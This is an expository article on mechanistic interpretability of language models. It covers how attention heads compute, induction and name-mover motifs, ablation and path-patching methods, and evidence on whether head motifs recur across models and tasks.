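# Cataloguing attention-head motifs versus explaining whole-model behaviour

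## Attention heads, head motifs and the two aims of interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the internal parts of trained neural networks to work out how the networks compute their outputs. In language models, much of this work concerns attention heads, the units that carry information from one place in a text to another. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads. Training shapes what each one does, and researchers have repeatedly found heads in different models that seem to do the same thing. Some researchers want to catalogue these recurring heads as standard parts. Others want to explain everything a model does, and single heads may or may not be the right units for that explanation. Both projects start from the transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

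### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 to 130,000 entries. The model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

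Inside the model each token position starts out as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that encodes the token. Every layer then adds something to that vector. The running total at each position is the residual stream. A layer has two parts: a set of attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feedforward network (also called an MLP), which works on each position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two steps of layer $l$ at position $i$ as

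$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h} \text{Attn}^{l,h}(X_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid}}),$$

where $h$ runs over the heads of the layer and $X_{\le i}$ stands for the residual streams at position $i$ and all positions before it. After the last layer $L$, the model multiplies the vector at the final position $n$ by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$. The result is one score per vocabulary entry, the logit, and a softmax (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) turns the logits into probabilities:

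$$P(t_{n+1} \mid t_1,\dots,t_n) = \text{softmax}(x_n^{L} W_U).$$

Every component adds to the residual stream, so the logits are a sum with one term for each head, one for each feedforward network and one for the original token vector. A normalisation step before each block complicates this a little. Researchers can therefore ask how much a particular head raised or lowered a particular token's logit. Because the additions stay in the stream, a head in a late layer can also read what a head in an early layer wrote.

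Many of the studies use GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers label its heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 10.7 is head 7 of layer 10.

### What one head computes

A head selects positions to read from, and it transforms what it reads before adding the result to the current position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that these two jobs separate cleanly in the mathematics, and named them the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

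The QK circuit produces the attention weights. For the current position $i$ and each position $j$ up to and including $i$, it computes a score from the two residual streams, and a softmax over $j$ turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}.$$

Multiplying $x_i$ by $W_Q$ gives a query, multiplying $x_j$ by $W_K$ gives a key, and the score is high when the query and key align. The dimension of the head's internal vectors, such as queries and keys, is $d_h$, often 64 or 128. If three positions have scores of 4, 1 and 0, their weights are 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent, so a position with a modestly higher score can receive nearly all the attention. The table of all the weights for a text is the head's attention pattern on that text.

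The OV circuit determines what the head writes at position $i$:

$$\text{Attn}(X_{\le i}) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O.$$

Once a head's attention weights are fixed, the current token has no further influence on the head's output. In models with a single attention layer, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Any such head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it writes the same thing when it attends to "keep" from "in" as from "at".

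A head's attention weights at each position always sum to one, so the head must attend to something. When nothing in the text matches, it puts its weight on a default token, often the first, and copies very little from it. Researchers call this token an attention sink. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that, at the layers tested, spreading a head's sink weight evenly over the last 64 tokens did more damage than deleting the head's output. A strong line in a plot of an attention pattern can therefore mean that the head is doing little.

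### The induction head, step by step

The best-known recurring type of head continues repeated sequences. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". "Nathan" splits into two tokens, "N" and "athan", so the text has the form [A][B] … [A], and the right continuation is [B]. After "N" alone, GPT-2 spreads its prediction over common continuations such as "athan" and "ancy", but after the full text it is much more confident of "athan".

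The first "N" is at position 1, "athan" is at position 2 and the second "N" is at position 10. The simplest mechanism uses two heads in different layers.

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head acts at position 2. Its QK circuit favours the position immediately before, so it attends to position 1. Its OV circuit adds to the residual stream at position 2 a vector that encodes "the token before this one is N". It does the same at every other position, so that each token now carries a label naming its predecessor.
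2. In the later layer, the induction head acts at position 10. Its query encodes the current token, "N". Its keys encode the labels, and the label at position 2 matches. Most of the attention goes to position 2.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies. It adds to the residual stream at position 10 a vector that, after multiplication by $W_U$, raises the logit of "athan".

The algebra shows where the match comes from. Write $W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}$ for the OV matrix of the previous-token head. After that head has acted, the residual stream at position $j$ is roughly $x_j + x_{j-1}W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}$. Put this into the induction head's score, leaving out the scaling, and it becomes

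$$x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top} \;+\; x_i W_{QK} (W^{\text{prev}}_{OV})^{\top} x_{j-1}^{\top}.$$

The first term compares the current token with the token at $j$. The second compares it with the token *before* $j$, and in an induction head, training has made this term large when the two match. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because one head's output feeds into another head's keys. Induction heads need an earlier head to attach the labels, which explains why Elhage and colleagues found them only in models with at least two attention layers. One-layer models do copy tokens from the context, but only into places where statistics learned in training make the token plausible. The induction rule works for any A and B, including pairs the model has never seen together.

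Because a head's QK and OV circuits are independent, each can be tested separately. Their matrices are hard to analyse directly in large models, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to tokens that earlier followed the current one (prefix matching), which tests the QK circuit, and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying), which tests the OV circuit.

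### Ablation and path patching

A head may attend to the right token without the model using the head's output. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers intervene on the computation. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which they replace a component's output with something uninformative and see what changes.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 Small on sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other something. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". It ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, possibly because later components rely on the head's average output as a roughly constant input. The researchers therefore replaced the output with its average over sentences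 built from the same template but with three unrelated names. This removes the information about who gave a drink to whom but keeps the grammar.

A small effect from ablating a component is weak evidence that the component did little in the intact model, because other components can take over its role. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that copy the correct name to the output, other heads that had been nearly inactive began to copy it.

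Path patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on the original sentence and on a counterfactual one, here with the names changed. The researcher then reruns the original sentence, but replaces the value along one route, such as from head 9.9 directly to the logits, with the value from the counterfactual run. If the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrinks, that route carried information the task needed. Because everything off the route keeps its original input, the method can separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads.

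Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turned this into a way of grading explanations. An explanation becomes a list of the routes that are supposed to matter. They feed unrelated text into every other route and measure how far the model's loss (its prediction error) moves on each token. The score is

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with only the listed routes intact}}{\text{average change with none of them intact}}.$$

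They graded the induction account given above on a small model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no feedforward networks. A score of zero means that the explanation does no better than claiming the model's two induction heads are irrelevant. The three-step account scored 28.2 per cent. The score rose to 48.6 per cent when they revised the account to let the induction heads read the tokens at positions $i$ and $j$ through first-layer heads as well as directly. Most of the remaining gap seems to come from the keys, which draw on tokens earlier than $j-1$. This makes sense because a match on several tokens in a row predicts the next token better than a match on one. The standard account therefore gets the outline of the mechanism right but leaves out more than half of what these two heads do, in a model much simpler than any in practical use.

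### What counts as a motif

A head motif is an operation that recurs in heads of different models or in different tasks. A motif is defined by which tokens the head attends to and what it writes when it attends to them. For example, a head might attend to the token after an earlier copy of the current token and raise the attended token's logit. "Attends to the previous token" is an incomplete description of a motif because it omits what the head writes.

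An attention head's pattern, operation and role are easy to confuse. The pattern is where the head attends on some text, and it comes from the QK circuit alone. The operation is the head's full rule, which combines QK and OV. The role is what the operation contributes to one task as part of a circuit, which is a set of components and connections that together produce one behaviour.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the Mary-and-John task, 26 heads in seven classes, includes heads that share an attention pattern but differ in operation. At the end of the sentence, three "name mover" heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its logit. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the "negative name movers", attend to names in the same way but lower their logits. Someone who looked only at the attention patterns would therefore have grouped all five heads together. To check that these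 effects were general, the researchers fed a range of names through the heads' OV circuits. For the name movers, the input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. For the negative name movers, the same test with the sign reversed gave 98 per cent, against 12 per cent for an average head.

In the same circuit, induction heads perform their usual operation in an unfamiliar role. At the second "John", they attend to the token after the first "John". Later heads use the result as a sign that "John" has already occurred twice, which rules him out as the answer, rather than to predict a continuation. Naming a head after its role can also mislead, by making its operation seem too narrow. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that head 10.7 has a much more general operation than its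 label suggests, one that is not specific to people's names.

How much variation to allow within a motif is partly a matter of choice. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head that works on rhyming verse. When a line ends with an "ee" sound, the head attends from there to the line break after an earlier word with that sound, and copies the line break. The match doesn't require a repeated token. The copying is ordinary induction but the matching is looser, so it seems reasonable to treat this head as a variant of the induction motif, provided the catalogue specifies the kind of match. Otherwise, "induction head" could come to cover any head that copies something relevant.

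### What catalogues exist

A useful catalogue entry gives the matching rule, the thing written and a test that someone can run on a new model. It should also list the models and layers where researchers have found the head, and any interventions that show the model relies on it. The core of four entries might look like this:

| Head | Attends to | Writes | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | The token immediately before | A label with that token's identity, which later heads can read | Average attention one position back |
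| Induction head | The token that followed an earlier copy of the current one | A higher logit for the attended token | Prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens |
| Name mover | Names earlier in the text | A higher logit for the attended name | Input name among the top outputs of the OV circuit |
| Negative name mover | Names earlier in the text | A lower logit for the attended name | The same, with the sign reversed |

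The ambition dates from at least 2021, when Elhage and colleagues studied tiny models in the hope of finding "simple algorithmic patterns, motifs, or frameworks" that would carry over to larger ones. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collects several dozen named heads and sorts them into four stages modelled on human problem-solving: recalling knowledge, identifying what is in the context, reasoning, and preparing the answer. The survey also records the model families in which researchers found each head and, for some heads, the input, output and usual depth in the network.

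The entries differ in kind. "Previous Head" and "Induction Head" name operations, while "Correct Letter Head" names a role in multiple-choice questions. "Truthfulness Head" labels heads whose activity correlates with true answers, without specifying what they match or what they write. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) also sorts heads by role. It uses questions labelled by the cognitive function they are meant to require, and a classifier that picks out the heads associated with each function. Such work may well identify heads worth studying, but it does not produce motifs in the strict sense.

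Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, built a catalogue without running the models. For each head they computed $M = W_E W_{OV} W_U$, where $W_E$ is the matrix of token vectors. $M$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry measures how strongly attending to the row's token promotes the column's token. They counted a head as implementing "country to capital" if, for at least 15 per cent of a list of countries, the capital was among the highest entries in the country's row (the top 10 in most of the models, the top 25 in the Llama models). They mapped 20 such relations in six models. In one test, deleting the heads they had identified for country-to-capital cut accuracy on that task from 97 per cent to zero, while deleting random heads left it at 95. To describe heads without choosing a relation first,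 they gave a language model the strongest entries in each head's $M$, and it produced descriptions for 62 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B.

These numbers are impressive for a method that needs only the weights, but the method covers only the OV half of each motif, not when the head attends. For example, for the relation between a word and its last letter in Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the score from the weights and the head's actual output was 0.67 when the researchers made the head attend only to the word, but 0.36 when it attended freely.

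Other projects have the reverse limitation. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) trained an image model on 72 million attention patterns from models that write code, and used it to find recurring patterns. *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models* places heads from several models on one map by how similar their patterns are. Both methods scale well because attention patterns can be compared between models in a way that internal vectors cannot. But neither examines what a head writes, so a map of this kind could easily put name movers and negative name movers side by side.

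The largest collection appeared in 2026. In May the AI company Anthropic released HeadVis, the tool that Luger and colleagues describe. In June Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability data, had used the tool to make pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Each page shows the texts on which the head is most active, its attention patterns and several summary statistics. The code in Anthropic's *headvis* repository can also break a single act of attention down into the learned features that contributed to it. Lin and Chanin show one head, from the small model Qwen 3.5 0.8B, that repeats the species name "Glenea anticepunctata" by attending from each piece of the name to the piece that followed it the last time the name appeared. They found it by ranking the model's 192 heads by induction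 score, the average attention a head gives to the token that induction would pick out.

That is a large supply of raw material, but it is still far from a catalogue of 36,000 motifs. The search tool on Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.6-27B* page offers four measures: induction score, previous-token score, how widely the head spreads its attention, and how much it attends to the current position. Only the first two correspond to named motifs, and all four describe the attention pattern alone. A head that attends to the induction token and suppresses it would get the same induction score as one that copies it. Someone still has to examine a head's OV circuit and run interventions before its page can become a catalogue entry.

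### A library of parts, or an account of the whole

The argument for a library of head motifs is that its entries can be reused. A programmer who recognises a standard sorting routine in a compiled program does not need to read it line by line. Similarly, an analyst who recognises an induction head in a new model may already know much about it. An entry succeeds if people can find the head in other models and predict what it will do there, even if most of each model remains unexplained.

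The other aim, explaining the whole, is harder to meet because the explanation has to leave little out. "The whole" can mean all of a model's computation or only everything behind a given output. This aim is attractive because a partial account might miss the part that matters. Much of the early work on motifs was done with both aims in mind. Olsson and colleagues wrote that their ultimate goal was to reverse-engineer frontier models, and they hoped that this would help with safety problems in present and future systems. The two aims still lead to different next steps and different judgements of how much a growing list of recognised heads is worth on its own.

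Critics of the library can press four objections:

- Many heads do several jobs, so a label earned on one task may describe only a fraction of the head; in a census of the 1,024 heads of the model Mistral-7B, *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* found that the median head's best-fitting operation accounted for less than a quarter of its attention outside the sinks.
- Known motifs may account for little of a model's computation, about two-thirds of whose parameters, by the estimate of Elhage and colleagues, sit in the feedforward networks rather than in the heads.
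- The motifs may depend on the decision to cut the model into heads, and could split, merge or vanish if researchers described the same computation in other units.
- Knowing the motifs may not have helped anyone to detect unsafe behaviour, which is a large part of why people wanted to understand these models in the first place.

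## Do the same heads recur across models and tasks?

A catalogue of head motifs is useful only if its entries carry over to models and tasks that nobody has studied yet. The argument that they do has three premises:

1. The same motifs appear in different models.
2. One model uses the same heads for different tasks.
3. Someone who recognises a motif can therefore predict something about a new case.

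The same heads could recur across all models and tasks and still be of little use for prediction. If "mover head" meant only that a head copies something somewhere, researchers could find mover heads in every model and learn almost nothing from the label. They therefore need separate evidence that such labels are predictive.

### Induction heads in many models

Most of the evidence on recurrence concerns the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They argued that induction heads form in models of every size with more than one layer. They also made the stronger claim that these heads provide most of a model's in-context learning, meaning the improvement in its predictions as it reads more of a text.

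"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. The gap grew abruptly after a model had trained on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, then stayed constant. Induction heads formed in the same window, which could mean that they caused the improvement or that some other change produced both. The researchers therefore changed the architecture in a way that shifted when induction heads formed, and the improvement in in-context learning shifted with it.

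Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence. For small attention-only models, they rate the evidence for the ambitious claim as strong and causal because it comes from ablations and reverse-engineered weights. For small models that also have feedforward networks, they still have causal evidence but rate it as medium. For large models, they have only correlations to support the ambitious claim. Even for the weaker claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning in large models, they have only correlations and worked examples of particular heads.

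This weakness is less serious for a catalogue, which only needs induction heads to exist in large models and perform the same operation there, even if they don't explain most of in-context learning. It would be a bigger problem if heads that pass the test on repeated random tokens did something else on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues did find such heads going beyond literal repetition, for instance by matching a word to its counterpart in another language during translation. That operation is broader than the one the test measures, but clearly related to it.

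D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, worked out one exact form of looser matching. They studied synthetic sequences in which each token depends on the $k$ tokens before it. A two-layer induction circuit can give every earlier position $s$ a weight that depends on $c_s$, the number of those $k$ preceding tokens that match the current context. In a simplified form, the probability it assigns to token $m$ is

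$$P(m) = \frac{\sum_{s} e^{\beta c_s}\,[x_s = m]}{\sum_{s} e^{\beta c_s}},$$

where $[x_s = m]$ is 1 if the token at $s$ is $m$ and 0 otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets how sharply the circuit prefers full matches. Suppose $k = 2$, "cat" once followed a full match, "dog" five times followed a match on one token, and nothing else is in the text. With $\beta = 2$ the circuit gives "cat" 60 per cent and "dog" 40. With $\beta = 5$ "cat" gets 97 per cent. Transformers that the researchers trained on such sequences developed the attention patterns that the construction predicts.

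Two heads with different values of $\beta$ can both pass the test on repeated random tokens and still behave differently whenever a text contains only partial matches. An entry for the induction motif should therefore record how sharply the head matches. Without that, the entry predicts the head's behaviour well on exact repeats but only loosely on other text.

*Induction Mosaic*, the widest survey, uses heatmaps to show the induction score of every head in about 40 open models on repeated random tokens. Some of these are small models trained specially for interpretability. The scores are good evidence about the matching half of the motif, though not about the copying half, across many more architectures than anyone has reverse-engineered.

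Some evidence also comes from the weights. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined five models from the open Pythia family, which share their training data and range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Of the 1,088 heads in these models, 100 put more than 15 per cent of their attention on the token that induction would pick out. Compared with other heads in the same layers, these 100 also had QK circuits that responded more strongly to the output of earlier previous-token heads. So the two-step mechanism first worked out in tiny models without feedforward networks seems to hold in ordinary models too.

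There is less evidence for other motifs. Bayat Makou and colleagues' review of earlier work mentions successor heads, which Gould and colleagues found in several model families. These heads make a model more likely to predict the next item in an ordered series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". The review also describes a study in which Tigges and colleagues tracked the circuit for the Mary-and-John task through training, in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The algorithm stayed stable while the heads that carried it out changed. If that is typical, a catalogue can list operations, but we should not expect the same heads always to perform them.

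### Newer architectures and newer models

Most of these results come from models with standard attention, in which each head computes its own keys and values from the residual stream. In multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, each layer first compresses the residual stream at each position into one short vector, and all the layer's heads derive their keys and values from that vector. The layer encodes positional information separately. This design saves a great deal of memory, and DeepSeek uses it in models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

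S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a small model of this type, with 114 million parameters and 24 layers of eight heads. They classed five of its 192 heads as induction heads, all in layer 12. Strong previous-token heads, which put about 95 per cent of their attention one position back, are in earlier layers. The familiar two-step arrangement therefore appears to persist despite a substantial change in how heads obtain their keys and values.

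The clustering in one layer is more doubtful. S and colleagues suggest that the shared vector makes it efficient for induction heads to work side by side, but they trained only one model, from one random seed, and did not compare it with a standard-attention model trained on the same data. They measured induction on 50 passages from simple stories, where a head may attend to a word because it is plausible there rather than because it followed an earlier match. Olsson and colleagues had used random tokens to rule this out. The five heads scored between 0.19 and 0.25, so most of their attention went elsewhere, and S and colleagues did not ablate any of them.

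Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared four recent models from three families: Qwen3 in two sizes, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The models had to complete prompts that state the truth values of A and B, define C by a formula and ask for C. From the attention patterns, the researchers sorted heads into three roles:

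- Splitting heads attend to commas, which separate one clause from the next.
- Transmission heads gather information within a clause and carry it to the clause's last token.
- Fact-retrieval heads attend from the formula or the question back to the words "True" and "False".

The researchers then removed the leading heads of each role and, as a control, random heads with no assigned role. In the larger Qwen3 model, when the facts came first in the prompt, removing eight transmission heads shifted the probability gap between the right and wrong answers by 0.34 towards the wrong one. The shift was 0.24 for fact-retrieval heads and 0.09 for splitting heads, while removing random heads changed almost nothing. The other model families did not show this pattern. Llama 3.1 answered only about 60 per cent of these two-way questions correctly before any removal, and this fell to about 55 per cent whichever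 role's heads they removed. Mistral's accuracy dropped sharply even when they removed random heads.

Similar attention patterns occur in all three families, but only the Qwen3 ablations showed that the roles are distinct. Chen and colleagues suggest that this difference may reflect how well each model handles the task. It may also mean that heads with similar patterns do different things, since the sorting did not take their outputs into account.

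### One model, two tasks

Many heads could recur across models and still each be used for only one narrow task. A catalogue would then need an entry for every task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) point out in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that a separate circuit for every task would leave researchers no better off than having the full model. To test for reuse, they compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads.

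One was the indirect-object task, the Mary-and-John task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 Small. In one example Matthew and Robert enjoy themselves at school, Robert then gives someone a ring, and the model should name "Matthew" as the recipient. GPT-2 Medium preferred the right name in all 1,000 test sentences. Merullo and colleagues used path patching backwards from the output, finding first the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on. They recovered the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described:

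1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "Robert" has occurred before.
2. Three inhibition heads pick up this signal and write a further one into the residual stream at the end of the sentence, marking the repeated name as one to avoid.
3. Mover heads, whose queries now carry that mark, attend to the remaining name and copy it. One negative mover head also lowers the logit of "Robert".

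The other task was coloured objects. The prompt describes, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. One solved example comes first, to show the format. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours in the question but chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time. Its circuit runs as follows:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "pencil" has occurred before.
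2. Three "content gatherer" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the question, mainly to "pencil" and "color", and write down which object it concerns.
3. Mover heads attend to the three colour words and copy the one that gets the most attention.

The sentences have little in common, but both tasks require the model to choose one item from a list in the context and copy it. In both, a repeated word guides the choice. "Robert" is a name to avoid, and "pencil" points to the colour to copy.

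Merullo and colleagues checked the content gatherers separately by blocking their attention to the question. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent, about what a random choice among three colours would give. Blocking the same number of other heads in the same layers left accuracy at 49.9 per cent. So without the content gatherers, the mover heads still copied a colour but no longer received any information about which one to copy.

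### What the 78 per cent measures

Merullo and colleagues found that the indirect-object and coloured-objects circuits share 25 of the 32 heads that belong to either one, or 78 per cent. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover belong only to the indirect-object circuit, and three content gatherers belong only to the coloured-objects circuit. Chance cannot explain this overlap, since two random sets of 29 and 28 heads, drawn from the model's 384, would share about two.

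The exact overlap depends on the cut-off for including heads in each circuit. At each stage of path patching, the researchers ranked the heads by importance and kept the top 2 per cent. They chose this cut-off because it was the strictest one that still included all the heads they had identified as part of the two circuits. They reported the overlap only at this cut-off, and it could be quite different at others. Any two circuits would overlap completely if every head were included. If only the top head at the final stage were kept, these two would share nothing there, because the negative mover 19.1 ranks first in the indirect-object task and the mover head 15.14 ranks first in coloured objects.

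Counting heads as in or out of a circuit also hides how much each one matters. Head 18.5 belongs to both circuits but matters much more for names than for colours. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap and give 78 per cent as their best estimate.

They also chose the second task because it seemed to call for a similar strategy, so the figure is weak evidence about two tasks picked at random. For comparison they analysed two other tasks. In the first, greater-than, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should rate numbers above 32 as more likely. Feedforward networks do most of this computation. In GPT-2 Small, the published greater-than circuit shares essentially no heads or behaviours with the indirect-object circuit. In GPT-2 Medium, a few induction heads and one mover head recur. The second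 task was recalling capital cities, where the answer comes from the model's memory, not the prompt.

| Comparison | Model | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object and coloured objects | GPT-2 Medium | 25 of the 32 heads in either circuit |
| Greater-than and indirect object | GPT-2 Medium | 3 of the 18 greater-than components |
| Greater-than and coloured objects | GPT-2 Medium | 4 of the 18 greater-than components |
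| Capital cities and both main tasks | GPT-2 Medium | 4 of the 16 capital-city components |
| Indirect object and coloured objects | GPT-2 Large | 5 of the top 10 heads |
| Indirect object and coloured objects | GPT-2 XL | 0 of the top 10 heads |

The rows use different denominators, so they can only be compared roughly. Even so, similar tasks clearly share more heads. The capital-city result is the most encouraging of the low figures because four of the seven heads that produce the answer are mover heads from the other two circuits, though the earlier steps differ. This is consistent with the idea that a few general operations, such as copying an attended item to the output, serve many otherwise dissimilar tasks.

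The evidence from the two larger models is more mixed. Merullo and colleagues looked there only at the heads with the largest direct effect on the output, and in GPT-2 XL the two tasks shared none of their top ten. Yet five of the ten heads from the indirect-object task behaved the same way when tested on coloured objects, four as mover heads and one as a negative mover. A larger model has more heads that can perform a given operation, so different tasks can use different ones. The premise that one model uses the same heads for different tasks therefore fails in the largest of these models. There is some support for the weaker premise that different tasks use heads with the same motif, which is all that a catalogue of operations requires.

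Work on a wider range of abilities has found both specialised and shared heads. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, searched Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters for heads that matter to mathematics, coding, rhyming and swearing. They switched off random sets of heads, measured accuracy each time, and estimated each head's effect with a regression that assumes only a few heads matter. Setting as few as five heads to zero lowered performance on the target ability by up to 60 per cent and left unrelated tasks largely intact. They also found "universal" heads whose removal damaged many abilities at once.

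The five-head result does not rule out reuse, because a head that only the mathematics tests depend on may still perform a general operation that those tests happen to need most. Universal heads do not prove that one operation is reused, either, because later layers may rely on a head's usual output whatever the task. Ablation scores only measure how much performance drops when a head is removed, so deciding between these readings would require examining what the heads attend to and what they write.

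### Using one circuit to predict another

GPT-2 Medium does badly on the coloured-objects task, even though its circuit for the task closely resembles the indirect-object circuit. To find out why, Merullo and colleagues looked at the heads that seemed to be missing. The three inhibition heads, 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13, were active, but they spread their attention over all the colour words and the answer to the solved example. Replacing their output with that from another prompt helped the model slightly. The negative mover put most of its attention on the first token and did very little.

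On the names task, inhibition heads make the mover heads attend less to whatever the inhibition heads attend to. If this holds in general, directing the inhibition heads at the two wrong colours should make the mover heads attend less to those colours. To test this, the researchers forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to split their attention evenly between the two wrong colours, and let the rest of the model run as usual.

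Accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5 per cent, and changing only the negative mover gave 78.1. The mover heads also changed as predicted. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, their attention to the right colour stayed high or rose, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Among the heads the researchers had not modified, those with the largest direct effect on the output in the original circuit also tended to gain the most (rank correlation 0.69).

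The effect on the mover heads is better evidence for the catalogue than the jump in accuracy. The researchers had not changed those heads directly, and researchers who knew only the names circuit could have predicted which way their attention would move. The jump in accuracy is less informative because the researchers knew which colours were wrong and in effect gave the model that information. A head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to will improve the answers if they direct its attention to the wrong ones.

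The same experiments show the limits of such predictions. Merullo and colleagues had to examine the inhibition heads to discover that they were unfocused on this task, because knowing the motifs did not reveal it. They speculate that the content gatherers, most of which are in layers 11 and 12, finish too late for inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13 to use the result. Nor did the label "mover head" indicate that head 19.15 is oversensitive to the word "brown" and copies it even when it is the wrong answer. The negative movers in GPT-2 Small mostly worked against the right answer, whereas the one in GPT-2 Medium works against the wrong one. An analyst who knows a head's motif can predict what the head will do once it attends to something, but can predict less reliably when it will attend there.

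This is one successful prediction, on one pair of tasks, in a model from 2019. But making the case for a catalogue requires results of this kind, which are much stronger evidence than another count of shared heads.

### How much a circuit depends on the sample

Merullo and colleagues extracted one circuit for each task, which would be enough if every task had only one. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this assumption by keeping the task fixed and changing only the words.

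The task was to copy a token from a repeated sequence. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the same five words again, and the model should produce the target. The researchers drew the words from four bands, grouped by frequency in the training data, and added a mixed control condition. They matched word length across the bands so that rare words were not also longer. For each of the five Pythia models, they drew three samples in each of the five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

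An automatic method called ACDC extracted the circuits. It treats the model as a network of connections between heads and feedforward networks. For each connection in turn, it substitutes the signal from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the five repeated words. If the output barely changes, ACDC deletes the connection. The remaining connections form the circuit. Removing them from the full model brought accuracy to zero, or within half a percentage point of it, in every case.

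Bayat Makou and colleagues measured overlap as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Share of circuit accuracy from connections found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% |
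| Pythia 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% |

In the largest model, two circuits for the same task and the same word-frequency band shared little more than a third of their connections. Circuits from different bands overlapped only slightly less. Someone who extracted one circuit from common words and one from rare words could easily have concluded that the model uses different mechanisms for the two.

The circuits nevertheless worked almost interchangeably. When the researchers ran a circuit from one sample on test data from another sample of the same band, it kept 99 to 102 per cent of its accuracy. Connections that appeared in only one band could not do the task alone. When added to the connections common to all bands, they helped on the other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own band. The likely reason is redundancy. If a signal can travel by several routes, ACDC can delete all but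 one of them, and small differences in wording may determine which one it keeps.

A method that found the same mechanism everywhere would also produce this result, so Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a case with two different mechanisms. They trained small transformers on two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and that answering from memory relied on feedforward networks. The same procedure found circuits for the two rules that overlapped very little (0.21, against 0.79 for repeated samples of one rule), and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The procedure can therefore detect a real difference, at least in a small model trained to have one.

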